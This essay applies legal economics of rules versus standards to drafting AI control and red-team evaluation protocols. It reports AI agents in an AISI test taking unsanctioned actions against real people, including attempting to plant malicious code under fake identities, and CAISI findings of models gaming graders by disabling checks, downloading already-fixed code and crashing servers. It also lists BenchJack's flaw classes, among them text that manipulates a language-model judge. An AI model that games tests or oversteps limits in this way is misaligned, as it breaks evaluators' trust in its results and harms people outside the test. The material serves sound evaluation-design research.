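# Rules or Standards for Writing AI Control and Red-Team Evaluation Protocols

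## What does an evaluation protocol specify, and what are rules and standards?

An AI evaluation is a structured test whose results support a claim about what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or how well the safeguards around it hold. The evaluation protocol is the document that specifies what the evaluator tests, what the tested party may do, how the scorer counts a run, and how the result may be used. Its wording matters most when the test is adversarial, meaning that someone is assigned to make the system fail. A protocol writer can make a clause a rule, whose content is settled before anyone acts ("no internet access"), or a standard, whose content is settled by judgement afterwards ("solve the task legitimately"). Legal scholars have compared the two forms for decades, but no published study appears to compare them directly in tests of AI safeguards. The evidence therefore comes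 mostly from law and economics and from capability tests, which measure what a model can do.

### Red teams and control evaluations

The term "red team" comes from military war games, in which American "blue teams" faced an enemy "red team". Cybersecurity borrowed it for people with hacking skills who try to break into a particular system to test its defences. In AI the meaning is looser. A 2025 account of a workshop on AI testing held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that many people take an AI red team to be a group of testers who try to get a model to produce unwanted outputs. The participants generally agreed that the methods are adversarial, and acknowledged that the field had no best practices for them. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) looks beyond the model and describes red teaming as emulating real-world attacks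 against end-to-end systems.

CSET points out that a successful red-team attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one does not prove that there is none. Each result describes the system only at one time and under specific conditions. The protocol records those conditions, so a reader who has not seen it cannot tell how much evidence a failed attack provides.

A control evaluation is an adversarial test that assumes the AI system itself is working against the safeguards around it. Those safeguards may include monitoring of the system's reasoning, human approval for consequential actions, limits on access to sensitive resources, and the ability to end a deployment. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the test as a game between a red team, which designs models that try to cause harm by subverting the controls, and a blue team, which sets up the monitoring and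 other protections. If even these models cannot cause an unacceptable outcome, the developer has some empirical support for calling the deployment safe. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* treats this work separately from tests of safeguards against human attackers. One of its evaluations tests whether an AI system can secretly copy out a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, while it completes a legitimate task monitored by a second model acting as judge.

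Five parties have a stake in the protocol: the tested model, the red team, the developer, the evaluator who runs the test, and the reader of the result. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), invited comments on draft guidance in January 2026, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the readers of evaluation reports. The roles can overlap. In a control evaluation, the tested model often plays the red team, while the evaluator mainly wants to learn about the safeguards. Developers may also help set the terms of their own test. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red-teaming practice, found that testers, particularly external ones, often negotiate their plans with developers and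 clients.

### The clauses of a protocol

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, issued guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), defines the protocol as "the full set of operational procedures carried out during an evaluation". This covers how evaluators choose test items, format prompts, query the model and score outputs. The definition suits tests in which a model answers questions, and the guidance does not cover red-team testing.

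An attack needs more than that, since somebody has to authorise it. Computer security has long had a document for the purpose. NIST's *Rules of Engagement (ROE)*, a glossary entry, describes guidelines and constraints that the parties establish before a security test and that give the testers authority to carry out defined activities without asking again. Much of what such a document contains appears in NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, which dates from 2008. Carried over to AI, it yields seven clauses:

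- Target: which system the red team may attack, and where that system ends. Security testers may receive a list of authorised network addresses. For an AI system the clause has to settle whether the target is the model alone or also its monitors, tools and human reviewers.
- Threat assumed: who the attacker is and what the attacker knows. The NIST guide separates an outsider with little or no knowledge of the target from an insider with, say, an ordinary employee's access. In a control evaluation the insider is the model, and the clause should cover what it knows about the monitoring.
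- Permitted actions: what the red team may do to the target. Organisations sometimes forbid particular tools or techniques, or allow them only at certain hours.
- Resources: the time, computing budget, number of attempts and expertise available to each side.
- Scoring: what counts as success, and which program, model or person decides.
- Stopping conditions: when the test ends early. A security test can stop at the point where one more action would cause damage.
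- Use of the result: which decisions the outcome may inform. NIST's list for security tests runs from corrective action to cost-benefit analysis. For an AI system the decision may be whether to release it.

The NIST guide also calls for testers to keep a step-by-step log, partly so that the organisation can tell the testers' actions from those of a real intruder. The equivalent in AI testing is the transcript, the record of what a model wrote and did during a run.

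It is hard to decide how tightly to draw these clauses. Fazelpour, Hadfield-Menell and Belli (2024) observe in *Red Teaming AI* that a system may appear non-discriminatory only because nobody put discrimination on the red team's agenda. Overly prescriptive targets, on the other hand, confine the team to risks that somebody has already anticipated. Scoring is similarly hard to specify. Everyone can agree that a leaked social security number is a privacy breach, but people will dispute how toxic an output is, or how long an attack must go on before it counts as a failure.

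### Rules, standards and precision

Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, an encyclopedia entry on the economics of law, distinguishes rules from standards only by whether the law gets its content before or after people act. The distinction sets aside the ordinary associations of "rule" with something strict and simple and "standard" with something flexible and subtle. In the entry's example, a rule might list the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply. A standard might prohibit releasing "hazardous substances" and leave a court to determine, after a release, whether the substance was hazardous.

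A clause on network use in a control evaluation can be written as a rule or as a standard. A rule might read, "The red-team model may connect only to the addresses listed in the annex." A standard might read, "The red-team model may use the network only in ways consistent with a fair test of the monitor." Under the rule, the red team can check a planned connection against the list before making it, while under the standard, a reviewer reads the transcript after the run and decides whether the network use was consistent with a fair test.

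Rules and standards differ by degree, and wording alone does not determine the difference. In Kaplow's account, a partial list or a statement of the criteria a court will use makes a law more rule-like. If everyone knows that the court will rely on a recent government study of dangerous substances, an open-ended prohibition works almost like a rule that incorporated the study. By the same reasoning, a clause that requires "legitimate" solutions becomes largely a rule once the evaluator has published enough decisions on what is legitimate.

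A clause left out of a protocol can also end up as a standard. In July 2026 AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models, with access to the open internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, nobody had specifically instructed the agents to avoid social engineering or to limit their use of that access. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project using fake identities. AISI stopped all runs within an hour of the security alert, then reviewed the transcripts to determine which actions had exceeded the test's scope. Investigators therefore decided much of the content of the limits on permitted actions after the agents had acted. This was a capability test, but a control evaluation could have the same gap.

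Timing is separate from precision, which is how finely a clause draws distinctions. Rules written in advance can be more precise than standards. Tax codes and many safety regulations are far more detailed than anything a jury would produce if asked what tax or what safety measures were appropriate. People often assume that standards are more precise because a judge can consider every relevant factor, but Kaplow objects that this would require a judge with virtually unlimited resources. The two dimensions give four combinations, shown here with invented wordings for the network clause.

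| | Coarse | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Content settled before the run (rule) | No network access. | The model may download software from three named repositories, up to a fixed volume, and may open no page that mentions the task. |
| Content settled after the run (standard) | One reviewer reads a summary and decides whether the network use as a whole was legitimate. | Two reviewers go through every connection in the transcript and decide on each, in the light of what the model fetched and why. |

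A developer who finds "no network access" too crude can therefore ask for a more detailed rule instead of accepting judgement after the event. Like most coarse rules, this one is over-inclusive, since it forbids downloading a harmless tool, and under-inclusive if somebody has left the solution on the local disk. More detail would reduce both errors but take more effort. Costs also depend on whether the requirement's content is decided before or after the event. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, finds that rules typically cost more to create and standards more to interpret and apply.

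### Exploiting the system and exploiting the test

In a school exam, breaking into the office where the answers are kept is always an offence, but an evaluator asks a red team to break into things. The team may attack the system under test but not the test itself. The same kind of act can therefore be a finding, which is evidence about the safeguards, or a foul, which spoils the measurement.

Suppose that a red-team model alters a log file. If the log feeds the monitor that would guard the real deployment, the evaluator has learned that the monitor depends on a record the model can change. If the log is the evaluator's own transcript of the run, the model has damaged the evidence and revealed nothing about the safeguards. Both files may be on the same machine, so only the target clause can distinguish them. It has to do so before the result comes in so that the red team knows which files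 it may alter.

A protocol has to tie permitted actions to the purpose of the measurement as well as to a list of machines. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in December 2025, describe models that were supposed to exploit a specific vulnerability in a server but instead crashed it with a generic denial-of-service attack. The models attacked the right server, but not in the way the test was meant to measure. At least 4.8 per cent of the logs from that internal benchmark contained a success achieved through this kind of cheating. The same crash would have been a valid result in a test of whether the server could stay up under attack.

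Two government bodies, AISI and CAISI, define cheating differently, though neither uses the word as a claim about a model's motive. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which reports attempts to cheat by every model tested, explains that its cyber tasks require models to hack, "but only within limits". It defines cheating as an action that is out of scope or explicitly disallowed by the rules, taken to reach the goal by a shortcut that the task should not permit. The part about explicitly disallowed actions works as a rule, but deciding what is out of scope or what counts as such a shortcut may need somebody's judgement. CAISI's definition is closer to a standard. Its background page, published by NIST, treats violating the evaluator's intent as cheating, even if the model broke no explicit rule and whether or not it understood that it was doing wrong.

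CAISI has good reason for its choice, because a success by an unintended route doesn't measure the intended skill, even if nobody thought to forbid that route. CAISI adds that loopholes make comparisons unfair, because they penalise models that keep more closely to the intent of the instructions. But a definition for discarding invalid results afterwards gives a red team little guidance beforehand. A cautious team that can't tell what the evaluator intended may not try a legitimate attack, which would make the safeguards look stronger than they are.

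### Specification gaming

AI researchers called this problem specification gaming before they met it in evaluations. A 2020 definition by Krakovna and colleagues, quoted in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), describes it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". A loophole is the gap in the wording that makes this possible. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a well-known case from the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. The designers rewarded an AI player for its score, and it learned to drive in small circles, picking up bonus items and crashing into other boats, because this earned more points than completing the race.

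Researchers soon began to collect such cases. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* summarised an early post on the subject, which included a block-stacking task that went wrong because of how its designers had specified the objective. The summary compares this with a student who copies in an exam to get a good grade. It also notes that gaming is sometimes welcome, since people want AI systems to find solutions that would not occur to a human. This matters especially for a red team, whose most valuable result may be an attack that the protocol's author never imagined.

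By 2023 one public collection held more than 70 examples. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* regards specification gaming as well established, but notes that most of the clear cases came from toy environments like the boat race and that none had been catastrophic. The early record is also of limited use for choosing between rules and standards. The scoring formula in CoastRunners was a rule in Kaplow's sense, because the designers fixed it before the boat moved and a program applied it without anyone asking whether the boat was racing. Such cases are good evidence of how a fixed formula fails when an AI system optimizes for it, but much weaker evidence of how a system behaves when a person will judge the run afterwards.

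## When is it worth settling a clause in advance?

Anyone watching the CoastRunners boat would have noticed that it was not racing, but somebody would have had to watch every run. The scoring formula took almost no work to apply once the designers had written it. A rule takes more work to write than a standard, but that work is done once for all later uses, whereas a reviewer has to decide what a standard requires each time it is applied. Legal economists have worked out when a rule takes less work overall. They wrote about speed limits, pollution and airline pilots, so applying their results to control evaluations means arguing by analogy with law.

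### From total cost to a break-even point

The analysis goes back to *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* by Ehrlich and Posner (1974). According to Fon and Parisi, in *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules*, Ehrlich and Posner argued that a legislature should choose how to frame a law based on total cost, and predicted that lawmakers would use rules more often where conduct is much the same from case to case.

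A law that fits its purpose badly also does harm. In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), Diver separated three qualities that a drafter wants. A rule is transparent if its words mean the same thing to everyone in its audience, accessible if people can apply it to a real situation without much effort, and congruent if it produces the behaviour the policy aims at.

Diver's example is the American rule that retires commercial pilots at 60. Suppose the policymaker wants pilots to stop flying when the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of finding and training replacements. A ban on flying after the sixtieth birthday is perfectly clear, but it grounds many pilots who should keep flying and may let some fly who should stop. A ban on anyone who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident" seems closer to the aim, but people will interpret it very differently.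 Tables combining age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements might be clear and accurate but would be laborious to use. Adding exceptions to the age limit raises the same problems. An exception for "reasonably healthy" pilots is vague, and one for pilots who can press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes is clear but has little to do with flying.

Diver also suggests measuring the three qualities by giving hypothetical cases to a sample of the rule's audience and asking them to apply the rule. Agreement with the rulemaker's answers would measure congruence, agreement among respondents would measure transparency, and the time they took would measure accessibility. Diver calls these measures expensive proxies, but an evaluator could do something similar cheaply by asking several reviewers to apply a draft clause to a dozen old transcripts.

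Kaplow then compared the two forms by when their costs arise. Eric Posner (a different Posner from Ehrlich's co-author) summarises the model in *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*. In the simplest case, nobody studies the law before acting, and the legislature enacts a standard if the one-time cost of writing a rule would exceed the cost of a court case multiplied by the expected number of accidents. If people take legal advice, a standard also adds the cost of that advice, because predicting a court's decision is harder than looking up a rule. A rule has the further benefit that people who would look it up, but would not pay for a prediction, follow the law more closely.

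For an evaluation protocol, the comparison reduces to a break-even number of runs. Let F_r and F_s be the cost of writing a clause as a rule and as a standard. Let v_r and v_s be the cost per run of following and applying each version, including the cost of any errors it produces. Over n runs the rule costs F_r + n × v_r and the standard costs F_s + n × v_s. The two totals are equal at

n* = (F_r − F_s) / (v_s − v_r)

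If the rule costs more to write and less per run, it becomes the cheaper form once the evaluator expects more than n* runs.

As an invented example, suppose a rule takes 200 hours to write and 0.1 hours per run to apply, while a standard takes 20 hours to write and 0.7 hours per run to apply. The rule takes 180 more hours to write but saves 0.6 hours per run, so the break-even number of runs, n*, is 300. If loopholes in the rule cause errors equivalent to 0.4 hours of work per run, the saving shrinks to 0.2 hours and n* rises to 900. If the errors are equivalent to 0.6 hours or more, the rule never makes up for its extra writing time.

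The formula reflects two general findings. Frequent use favours rules because adjudicators applying a standard have to match the same facts to the same consequences repeatedly (Korobkin, 2000, *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*). Varied or novel cases favour standards because a drafter would need many rules to cover them, most of which might never apply, while a single standard could give the adjudicator enough guidance to decide them.

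A drafter can also choose any level of detail between a rule and a standard. Fon and Parisi model this choice as maximising N × V − F − N × C, where N is how often the law applies, V is its value at each application, F is the cost of enacting it and C is the cost of each adjudication. More detail raises V and F and lowers C. The drafter should therefore add detail until the next addition would cost more to write than it would add in value and save in adjudication over all N applications, which means clauses that apply more often should be more detailed.

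### Rules that forbid too much or too little

The error term in the formula comes largely from rules that fit their purpose badly. Korobkin imagines a nuisance law meant to stop revellers from disturbing sleepers when they could easily avoid it. Lawmakers write it as a ban on noise above 100 decibels after ten at night. A reveller then plays a stereo at 99 decibels beside an open window, six inches from a sleeping neighbour, when he could have shut the window or worn headphones. The rule is under-inclusive because it allows conduct it was meant to prevent. It may even encourage such conduct, if revellers make as much noise as the law permits. An over-inclusive rule forbids or burdens conduct that doesn't conflict with its purpose. Korobkin's example is a requirement to fit a safety device, which applies even to a manufacturer whose design makes the device redundant.

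Over-inclusion and under-inclusion are not always serious errors. A park ordinance against leaving any rubbish also covers harmless biodegradable scraps, but picnickers lose little by carrying them home. In general, over-inclusion matters little when the forbidden conduct has little value. The same is true of under-inclusion when the permitted conduct does little damage.

A clause in a control evaluation may forbid conduct that the evaluator needs to see. Suppose a clause protects the transcript by barring the red team from altering any log file, including the one that feeds the monitor. If an AI system could alter that log in a real deployment, the test omits a realistic tactic and makes the safeguards look stronger than they are. The transcripts won't reveal the mistake, because the attack never took place. A clause that forbids too little is more likely to leave evidence, because when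 the red team wins with a tactic the clause should have barred, a reviewer can see this in the transcript and discount the result.

The two mistakes also have unequal consequences. Wrongly discounting the safeguards causes the developer some extra work or a delay, while wrongly trusting them may lead to the release of a system that can get past them. Continuing with the invented figures above, suppose the evaluator counts a missed weakness as equivalent to 60 hours of lost work. If the ban blocks a successful attack in one run out of a hundred, the average loss is 0.6 hours per run, enough to cancel the rule's whole advantage. This average understates the problem, because a ban that hides a weakness hides it in every run, so repeating the test won't reveal it.

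A protocol should not always lean towards permission, because a loophole can also hide a weakness by displacing the attack that the evaluator wanted to observe. In the CAISI case described earlier, the models that crashed the server did not show whether they could exploit the vulnerability. A scoring clause can also make the safeguards look better than they are, by defining success too narrowly. If an attack counts as successful only when the red team copies out all of a model's weights, a team that copies out nine-tenths of them is recorded as having failed. A protocol writer therefore has to ask which kind of error in each clause would overstate how well the safeguards work.

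Some broad bans are still worth having despite their drawbacks. To prevent another incident like AISI's, an evaluator might forbid all contact with outsiders. The ban is over-inclusive because it rules out social engineering, which a real attacker could well use. But it prevents a large harm, and the evaluator can recover much of the lost information by letting the red team approach simulated people instead.

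Standards avoid these errors only if somebody applies them well. Korobkin notes that an adjudicator can in theory draw the ideal line in each case. In practice, adjudicators make mistakes, save effort or pursue their own agendas. Mistakes in applying a rule tend to be more obvious and so easier to correct on appeal. People who cannot tell where a vague line runs may also stay well clear of it. A driver unsure what speed is "reasonable" may be over-cautious, and so may a red team unsure what the evaluator intended.

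The estimate of hours per run under the standard therefore needs to include errors as well. The comparison unfairly favors the standard if it counts how red teams will exploit the rule but assumes an ideal judge applies the standard. If mistaken reviews and excessive caution add 0.3 hours per run to the standard in the original example, n* falls from 300 to 200. If loophole errors also add 0.4 hours per run to the rule, n* is 360.

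### How well the model fits AI evaluations

AI evaluations often involve many runs, which should favour rules. The relevant number is how many runs a clause governs. AISI's 122 runs of a single challenge fall below the hypothetical break-even point of 300, but a clause on network use could govern dozens of challenges. The number of runs is not enough to decide the matter, though, because rules work least well when conduct varies. A thousand repetitions of one task resemble a thousand identical speeding cases, but a good red team looks for something new each time, so an evaluator who chooses a team for its inventiveness should expect varied conduct.

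AI models also change between runs. Korobkin calls it "chronological heterogeneity" when the right answer to the same facts changes over time. A safety device may be too expensive to require one year and cheap enough the next, so a rule on it needs rewriting while a standard of "cost-justified" precautions does not. In Fon and Parisi's model, a higher rate of obsolescence lowers the best level of detail, but when frequency also rises, the best level could go either way. AI evaluation may well be in that position, because the volume of testing favours detail but each new model may have abilities that nobody anticipated when the protocol was last revised.

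The break-even formula can account for this if n counts the runs before a clause goes out of date. Suppose an evaluator plans 1,000 runs, but a new model makes the rule obsolete after every 250. Writing the rule from scratch four times takes 800 hours and applying it takes another 100, for a total of 900. The standard takes less time, at 720 hours, even though 1,000 runs is well above the original break-even point. If each of the three revisions takes only 50 hours, the rule's total falls to 450 hours, well below the standard's. The choice therefore depends largely on whether the drafter can amend a clause without reopening the whole protocol.

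A standard can also change over the years even if its wording stays the same, because reviewers' idea of a "fair test" may shift. Fon and Parisi observe that standards adapt better to circumstances but produce less consistent results in the long run. An evaluator who wants to know whether this year's safeguards are better than last year's therefore has a reason to keep a slightly outdated rule for at least part of the test.

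The legal model fits worst when loopholes are reused. The formula treats errors as adding a steady amount of harm to every run, but a loophole does no harm until somebody finds it, and after that it may affect nearly every run. People share loopholes too, as tax avoidance shows, but runs of the same model start from the same weights, so other runs are likely to find the same loophole with almost no extra effort.

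If the red team in the original example finds a loophole after 500 runs, the rule has by then saved 300 hours in application, or 120 after subtracting the extra 180 hours it took to write. If the loophole then adds an hour of error to each run, the rule takes 0.4 hours more per run than the standard, and another 300 runs use up the saving. A ten-hour repair would save as much time as it took after ten runs. A rule can therefore still be worthwhile when a loophole is easy to reuse, provided the evaluator notices it quickly, because one amendment protects every later run. The evaluator will also have to spend time rechecking earlier results, which the simple formula leaves out.

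AI can also change the costs of drafting and review. The figures below show the original example with one or both costs changed. They leave out loopholes and other errors.

| Change to the illustrative example | Break-even number of runs |
|---|---|
| No change | 300 |
| A model does most of the reviewing, so the standard costs 0.2 hours per run | 1,800 |
| A model helps with drafting, so the rule takes 40 hours to write | About 33 |
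| Both | 200 |

Making intellectual work cheaper in general does not clearly favour either rules or standards, because rules benefit from cheaper drafting and standards from cheaper review. The table is also based on the assumption that the model reviews as well as a person would. If it makes more mistakes, the cost of the extra mistakes should be added to the figure for the standard.

Kaplow argues that complex rules can be worthwhile even if most people ignore them. With detailed rules on routes for hazardous cargo, for example, most drivers never need to learn the details, while regular hauliers find it worth the trouble. An evaluator can put a long protocol directly into a red-team model's instructions, and the model can read it with little effort, which removes much of the usual objection to detail. But the added detail also gives the model more wording to search for gaps. The formula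 also treats the burdens on both sides as known, so it leaves out the room that a standard gives a party with private knowledge of how burdensome compliance would be.

### Biased reviewers and missing numbers

Korobkin mainly criticizes the economic analysis for assuming that people respond rationally to the law. A large body of research shows that people systematically depart from rationality, and two of these departures are directly relevant to standards.

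Self-serving bias is the tendency to read ambiguous information in one's own favour. In experiments that Korobkin describes, people read the facts of a lawsuit and played either the plaintiff or the defendant, and each side thought the facts favoured its own case. Drivers are similarly likely to believe that their own speed is reasonable. Korobkin concludes that standards may lead to more violations, and less excessive caution, than economists expect.

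Self-serving bias should also produce more disputes. In the economic model, a case goes to court only if the plaintiff expects to win more than the defendant expects to lose. If their errors were random, this would be true of only about half of their disagreements. The bias makes each side more optimistic about its own case, which pushes most disagreements towards litigation. A clear rule leaves less room for such disputes in a control evaluation, where a developer may sincerely believe that a successful attack went beyond a fair test while the red team is just as sure that it did not.

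Hindsight bias can also affect rulings made after the fact. People who know how something turned out overestimate how likely they would have thought it beforehand. Korobkin suggests that this may lead adjudicators to apply standards too broadly, whereas economists had assumed that adjudicators' errors were as likely to go one way as the other. By analogy, a reviewer who knows that a network request ended in a leak may see it as more plainly improper than it looked when the red team made it. Throwing out that run would discard a valid finding and make the safeguards look more effective than they are. An evaluator could reduce the risk by having reviewers rule on each action before they learn whether the attack succeeded. The research concerns people, so it does not establish that a model acting as reviewer would show the same bias.

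Most of the economic analysis still holds despite this criticism. The biases change the burden a standard adds to each run, perhaps by a good deal, but repeating the same decision takes time whether or not the person making it is rational. Korobkin keeps the economic account as a starting point, though it provides only a list of considerations to weigh case by case, not a fixed formula for choosing between rules and standards. Korobkin remarks that this choice may itself be better suited to a standard than to a rule.

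Eric Posner has a more basic objection. To follow Kaplow's model, a legislature would need to know the cost of writing the rule and of enforcing the standard, the price of legal advice, the harm from an accident, and the chance of an accident with and without knowledge of the law. A legislature that knew all this could write the rule itself and would never need a standard. If it relies on rough guesses instead, it has to decide how much effort to put into guessing, then how much effort to put into that decision, and so on endlessly. Posner observes that, in practice, courts and legislatures mostly imitate what came before. He still accepts that economic models can help people notice considerations that matter even when nobody can measure them exactly.

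An evaluator can get some of these numbers more easily than a legislature can. Evaluators can time reviewers applying a standard in a pilot batch of runs, and drafters can record the hours they spend on a rule. The harm from loopholes that nobody has found yet is much harder to estimate. In the worked example, it determines whether the rule becomes worthwhile after 300 runs or never does.

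## How are bright-line rules exploited?

A fixed rule lets everyone see where the line is, including people who want to get as close to it as possible. Korobkin's reveller could settle on 99 decibels only because the law set the limit at 100. A rule also permits whatever its drafter overlooked, because nobody will judge the conduct afterwards. This would usually do little harm if people encountered the overlooked cases only by chance, but people change their behaviour to exploit a gap when they can gain from it. Suppose a rule gives the right answer in 99 of 100 equally likely situations. It will be wrong 1 per cent of the time if the situations arise at random, but nearly all the time if the tested party can choose its situation and has found the one the rule gets wrong.

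### Creative compliance

McBarnet (2001), in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, describes creative compliance, which means following the letter of the law while defeating the policy behind it. Unlike a tax evader, who might carry undeclared cash abroad in a suitcase, a creative complier pays lawyers to repackage a transaction so that an unwelcome law no longer seems to cover it. The lawyers look for conduct the law doesn't mention, exemptions they can restructure a transaction to fit, and precise definitions and thresholds they can stay just outside.

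McBarnet describes how some institutions, including student residences, responded to a British proposal to charge value added tax on domestic fuel. They sold their boilers, which stayed in the basement, to a separate company. The company bought the fuel, reclaimed the tax as a commercial enterprise, and sold hot water back to the institution. Nobody ended up paying the tax, because water was exempt from it.

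Another device, the "orphan subsidiary", exploited a definition. British law required a parent company to include its subsidiaries' losses and debts in its accounts. Under the Companies Act 1985, a company was a subsidiary if the parent owned more than half of its equity capital or controlled the composition of its board. A parent that wanted to keep a risky venture out of its accounts could take exactly half the shares, leave the rest to its bank, and let each side appoint half the directors. The venture met neither test. But the parent's directors had twice as many votes as the bank's, so the parent still controlled the decisions.

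Strict enforcement of the definition had helped to create this device. In the 1981 Argyll case, prosecutors won against directors who had included in their group accounts a company they had not yet fully acquired. The directors had argued that they effectively controlled it. The Department of Trade then issued a statement stressing that companies must keep to the specific definitions. Companies later cited the case and the statement to argue that they had no legal choice but to leave orphan subsidiaries out of their group accounts.

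An authority can't punish creative compliance until it has defeated the claim that the conduct was lawful. Even then, McBarnet points out, a tax scheme can fail in court without anyone calling it fraud. A red team that followed every written clause of a protocol would have a similar defence. The evaluator could still discount the result, but would struggle to show that the red team had broken the rules.

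McBarnet attributes creative compliance partly to the law's wording and partly to an attitude that treats the law as material to be worked on, and therefore wants tax authorities to change attitudes as well as statutes. This remedy is harder to apply in a control evaluation, because the evaluator asks the red team to take that attitude towards the safeguards. A model told to look for gaps in the monitor may well look for gaps in the protocol too.

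### Why one patch leads to another

When a government closes one loophole, people can find another. In Britain, employers and employees both pay national insurance, a charge on pay. Financial firms avoided it by paying part of their staff's salaries as large bonuses in shares, which were exempt and which staff could immediately turn into cash. The government then extended the charge to payment in any "traded commodity on a recognised exchange". Firms switched to fine wine, which had a clear cash value but did not trade on a recognised exchange.

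The amendment failed because it described the previous method of avoidance. It was meant to tax pay in any form, but its wording covered only things that resembled shares in one respect. Each amendment of this kind lengthens the code and adds a definition with its own boundary, which gives the next adviser more wording to exploit. Picciotto (2004), in *Constructing Compliance*, quotes McBarnet and Christopher Whelan, who call the approach behind such codes formalism and describe it as "the use of clearly defined, highly administrable rules", read literally and with an emphasis on uniformity. Citing the tax scholar David Weisbach among others, Picciotto adds that detailed rules lead to complexity, which may itself create uncertainty. Some tax systems therefore add a general anti-avoidance rule that lets officials look past a transaction's form to its substance.

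A control evaluation could go through the same cycle. Suppose a protocol allows the red team five attempts per task, to represent an attacker who can fail only a few times, and defines an attempt as a submitted answer. The red team can then practise against the monitor as often as it likes without submitting an answer. If the evaluator amends the clause to count every message sent to the monitor, the red team can practise on its own copy of the monitor instead. The clause was meant to limit how much the attacker could learn from failure, but the amendment blocks only one way of practising.

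### Cheating in CAISI's logs

The tax cases involve paid professionals looking for gaps. CAISI's December 2025 findings show that AI models also find gaps during ordinary capability tests. CAISI built a tool that uses language models to search its old evaluation transcripts for cheating, and people checked each successful case before CAISI reported it. The cases fall into two categories. In solution contamination, a model gets information it would not have in the real situation the test imitates. In grader gaming, it passes the automated scoring without doing the task.

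CAISI found successful cheating on three benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. In Cybench, models must solve hacking challenges by finding a secret string called a flag. In SWE-bench Verified, they must fix real past bugs in open-source software. In CVE-Bench, they must exploit known software vulnerabilities, and CAISI uses an internal version of this benchmark. The percentages below come from *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) and are lower bounds, because the search may have missed some cases.

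| Benchmark | What the models did | Models, with successful cases where CAISI gives a count | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (40 tasks) | Found flags or walkthroughs online (solution contamination) | GPT-5: 3; o3: 1 | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 tasks) | Read a later version of the code (solution contamination) | o3: 2 | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 tasks) | Passed the tests without a general fix (grader gaming) | o4-mini: 5 | 0.2% |
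| CVE-Bench, internal version (15 tasks) | Produced the required effect without the intended vulnerability (grader gaming) | Several, including Opus 4, o3, o4-mini, o1 and GPT-4o | 4.8% |

These models used openings like the ones McBarnet's tax advisers look for. Many Cybench challenges came from past competitions whose participants had published their solutions, and, according to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the instructions left a gap by not telling models that they couldn't look these up. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI had allowed internet access so that models could install software they needed, but o3 used this permission to download newer versions of the programs it was repairing, which already contained the bug fix.

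CVE-Bench had the highest rate, which includes the crashed servers described earlier. In one such task, GPT-4o was supposed to use a particular vulnerability to send the server into an endless loop, but the scorer checked only that the server had stopped responding. The instructions had not said that models must use the vulnerability, and CAISI has since corrected them. Several models from different developers exploited the same few tasks, so loopholes are reused across models as well as across runs of a single model.

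The five SWE-bench Verified cases involved unit tests, small programs that check whether a piece of code gives the expected results. In one, a built-in check failed whenever certain data overlapped. The bug report suggested removing the duplicates, but o4-mini disabled the check. In other cases it added special logic for the test cases that was unlikely to work as a real repair. All five cases came from o4-mini, so they made up 1 per cent of its attempts, compared with 0.2 per cent of attempts across all five models, which each tried every task once. They could have raised o4-mini's score by a percentage point against the other four models, which could change the order of two models with similar scores.

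Models attempted shortcuts much more often than they succeeded. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess a Cybench flag on at least one task, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess worked. All five models tested on SWE-bench Verified edited the tests at least once. These edits also failed, because the scoring system restores the test files before grading. The rates in the table are therefore low partly because scoring rules stopped shortcuts from working, and they do not show that models rarely look for shortcuts. They also describe models that are now more than a year old.

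The effect on scores has been larger in other cases. CAISI's *Background* reports that Scale AI caught models searching the web for answers to benchmark questions. When Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15 per cent. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developer claimed a score of 81.4 per cent on SWE-bench. The model had copied the fixes for roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the project's recorded history.

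### Audits that set out to break the scoring

CAISI looked for cheating by models that were supposed to be doing the tasks. Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, measured how high a system could score by cheating alone. Their tool, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to study a benchmark's code, list its flaws and build an exploit that earns the highest possible score without solving any tasks. The exploit must start the benchmark in the official way and use only information and actions available to a model during a normal run.

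BenchJack found 219 distinct flaws in ten popular benchmarks covering software repair, web browsing, desktop computing and other work. Its exploits achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them and scored below 90 per cent on the tenth, AgentBench, a collection of varied tasks. An earlier audit by Berkeley RDI, whose authors overlap with BenchJack's, covered eight benchmarks. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that the audit's exploits scored 100 per cent on six of them, about 98 per cent on GAIA and 73 per cent on OSWorld, again without solving any tasks. A month later BenchJack exceeded 90 per cent on OSWorld, so the earlier 73 per cent may have reflected the limits of the audit's search for exploits more than the strength of OSWorld's scoring.

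BenchJack's flaws fall into eight recurring classes:

- The agent and the scorer share an environment, so the agent can affect how the scorer works.
- The agent can reach the answers.
- The scorer runs code or processes data that the agent supplied, without protecting itself.
- Text in the agent's output can manipulate a language model that acts as judge.
- The scorer looks for particular words or strings that an answer can contain without being right.
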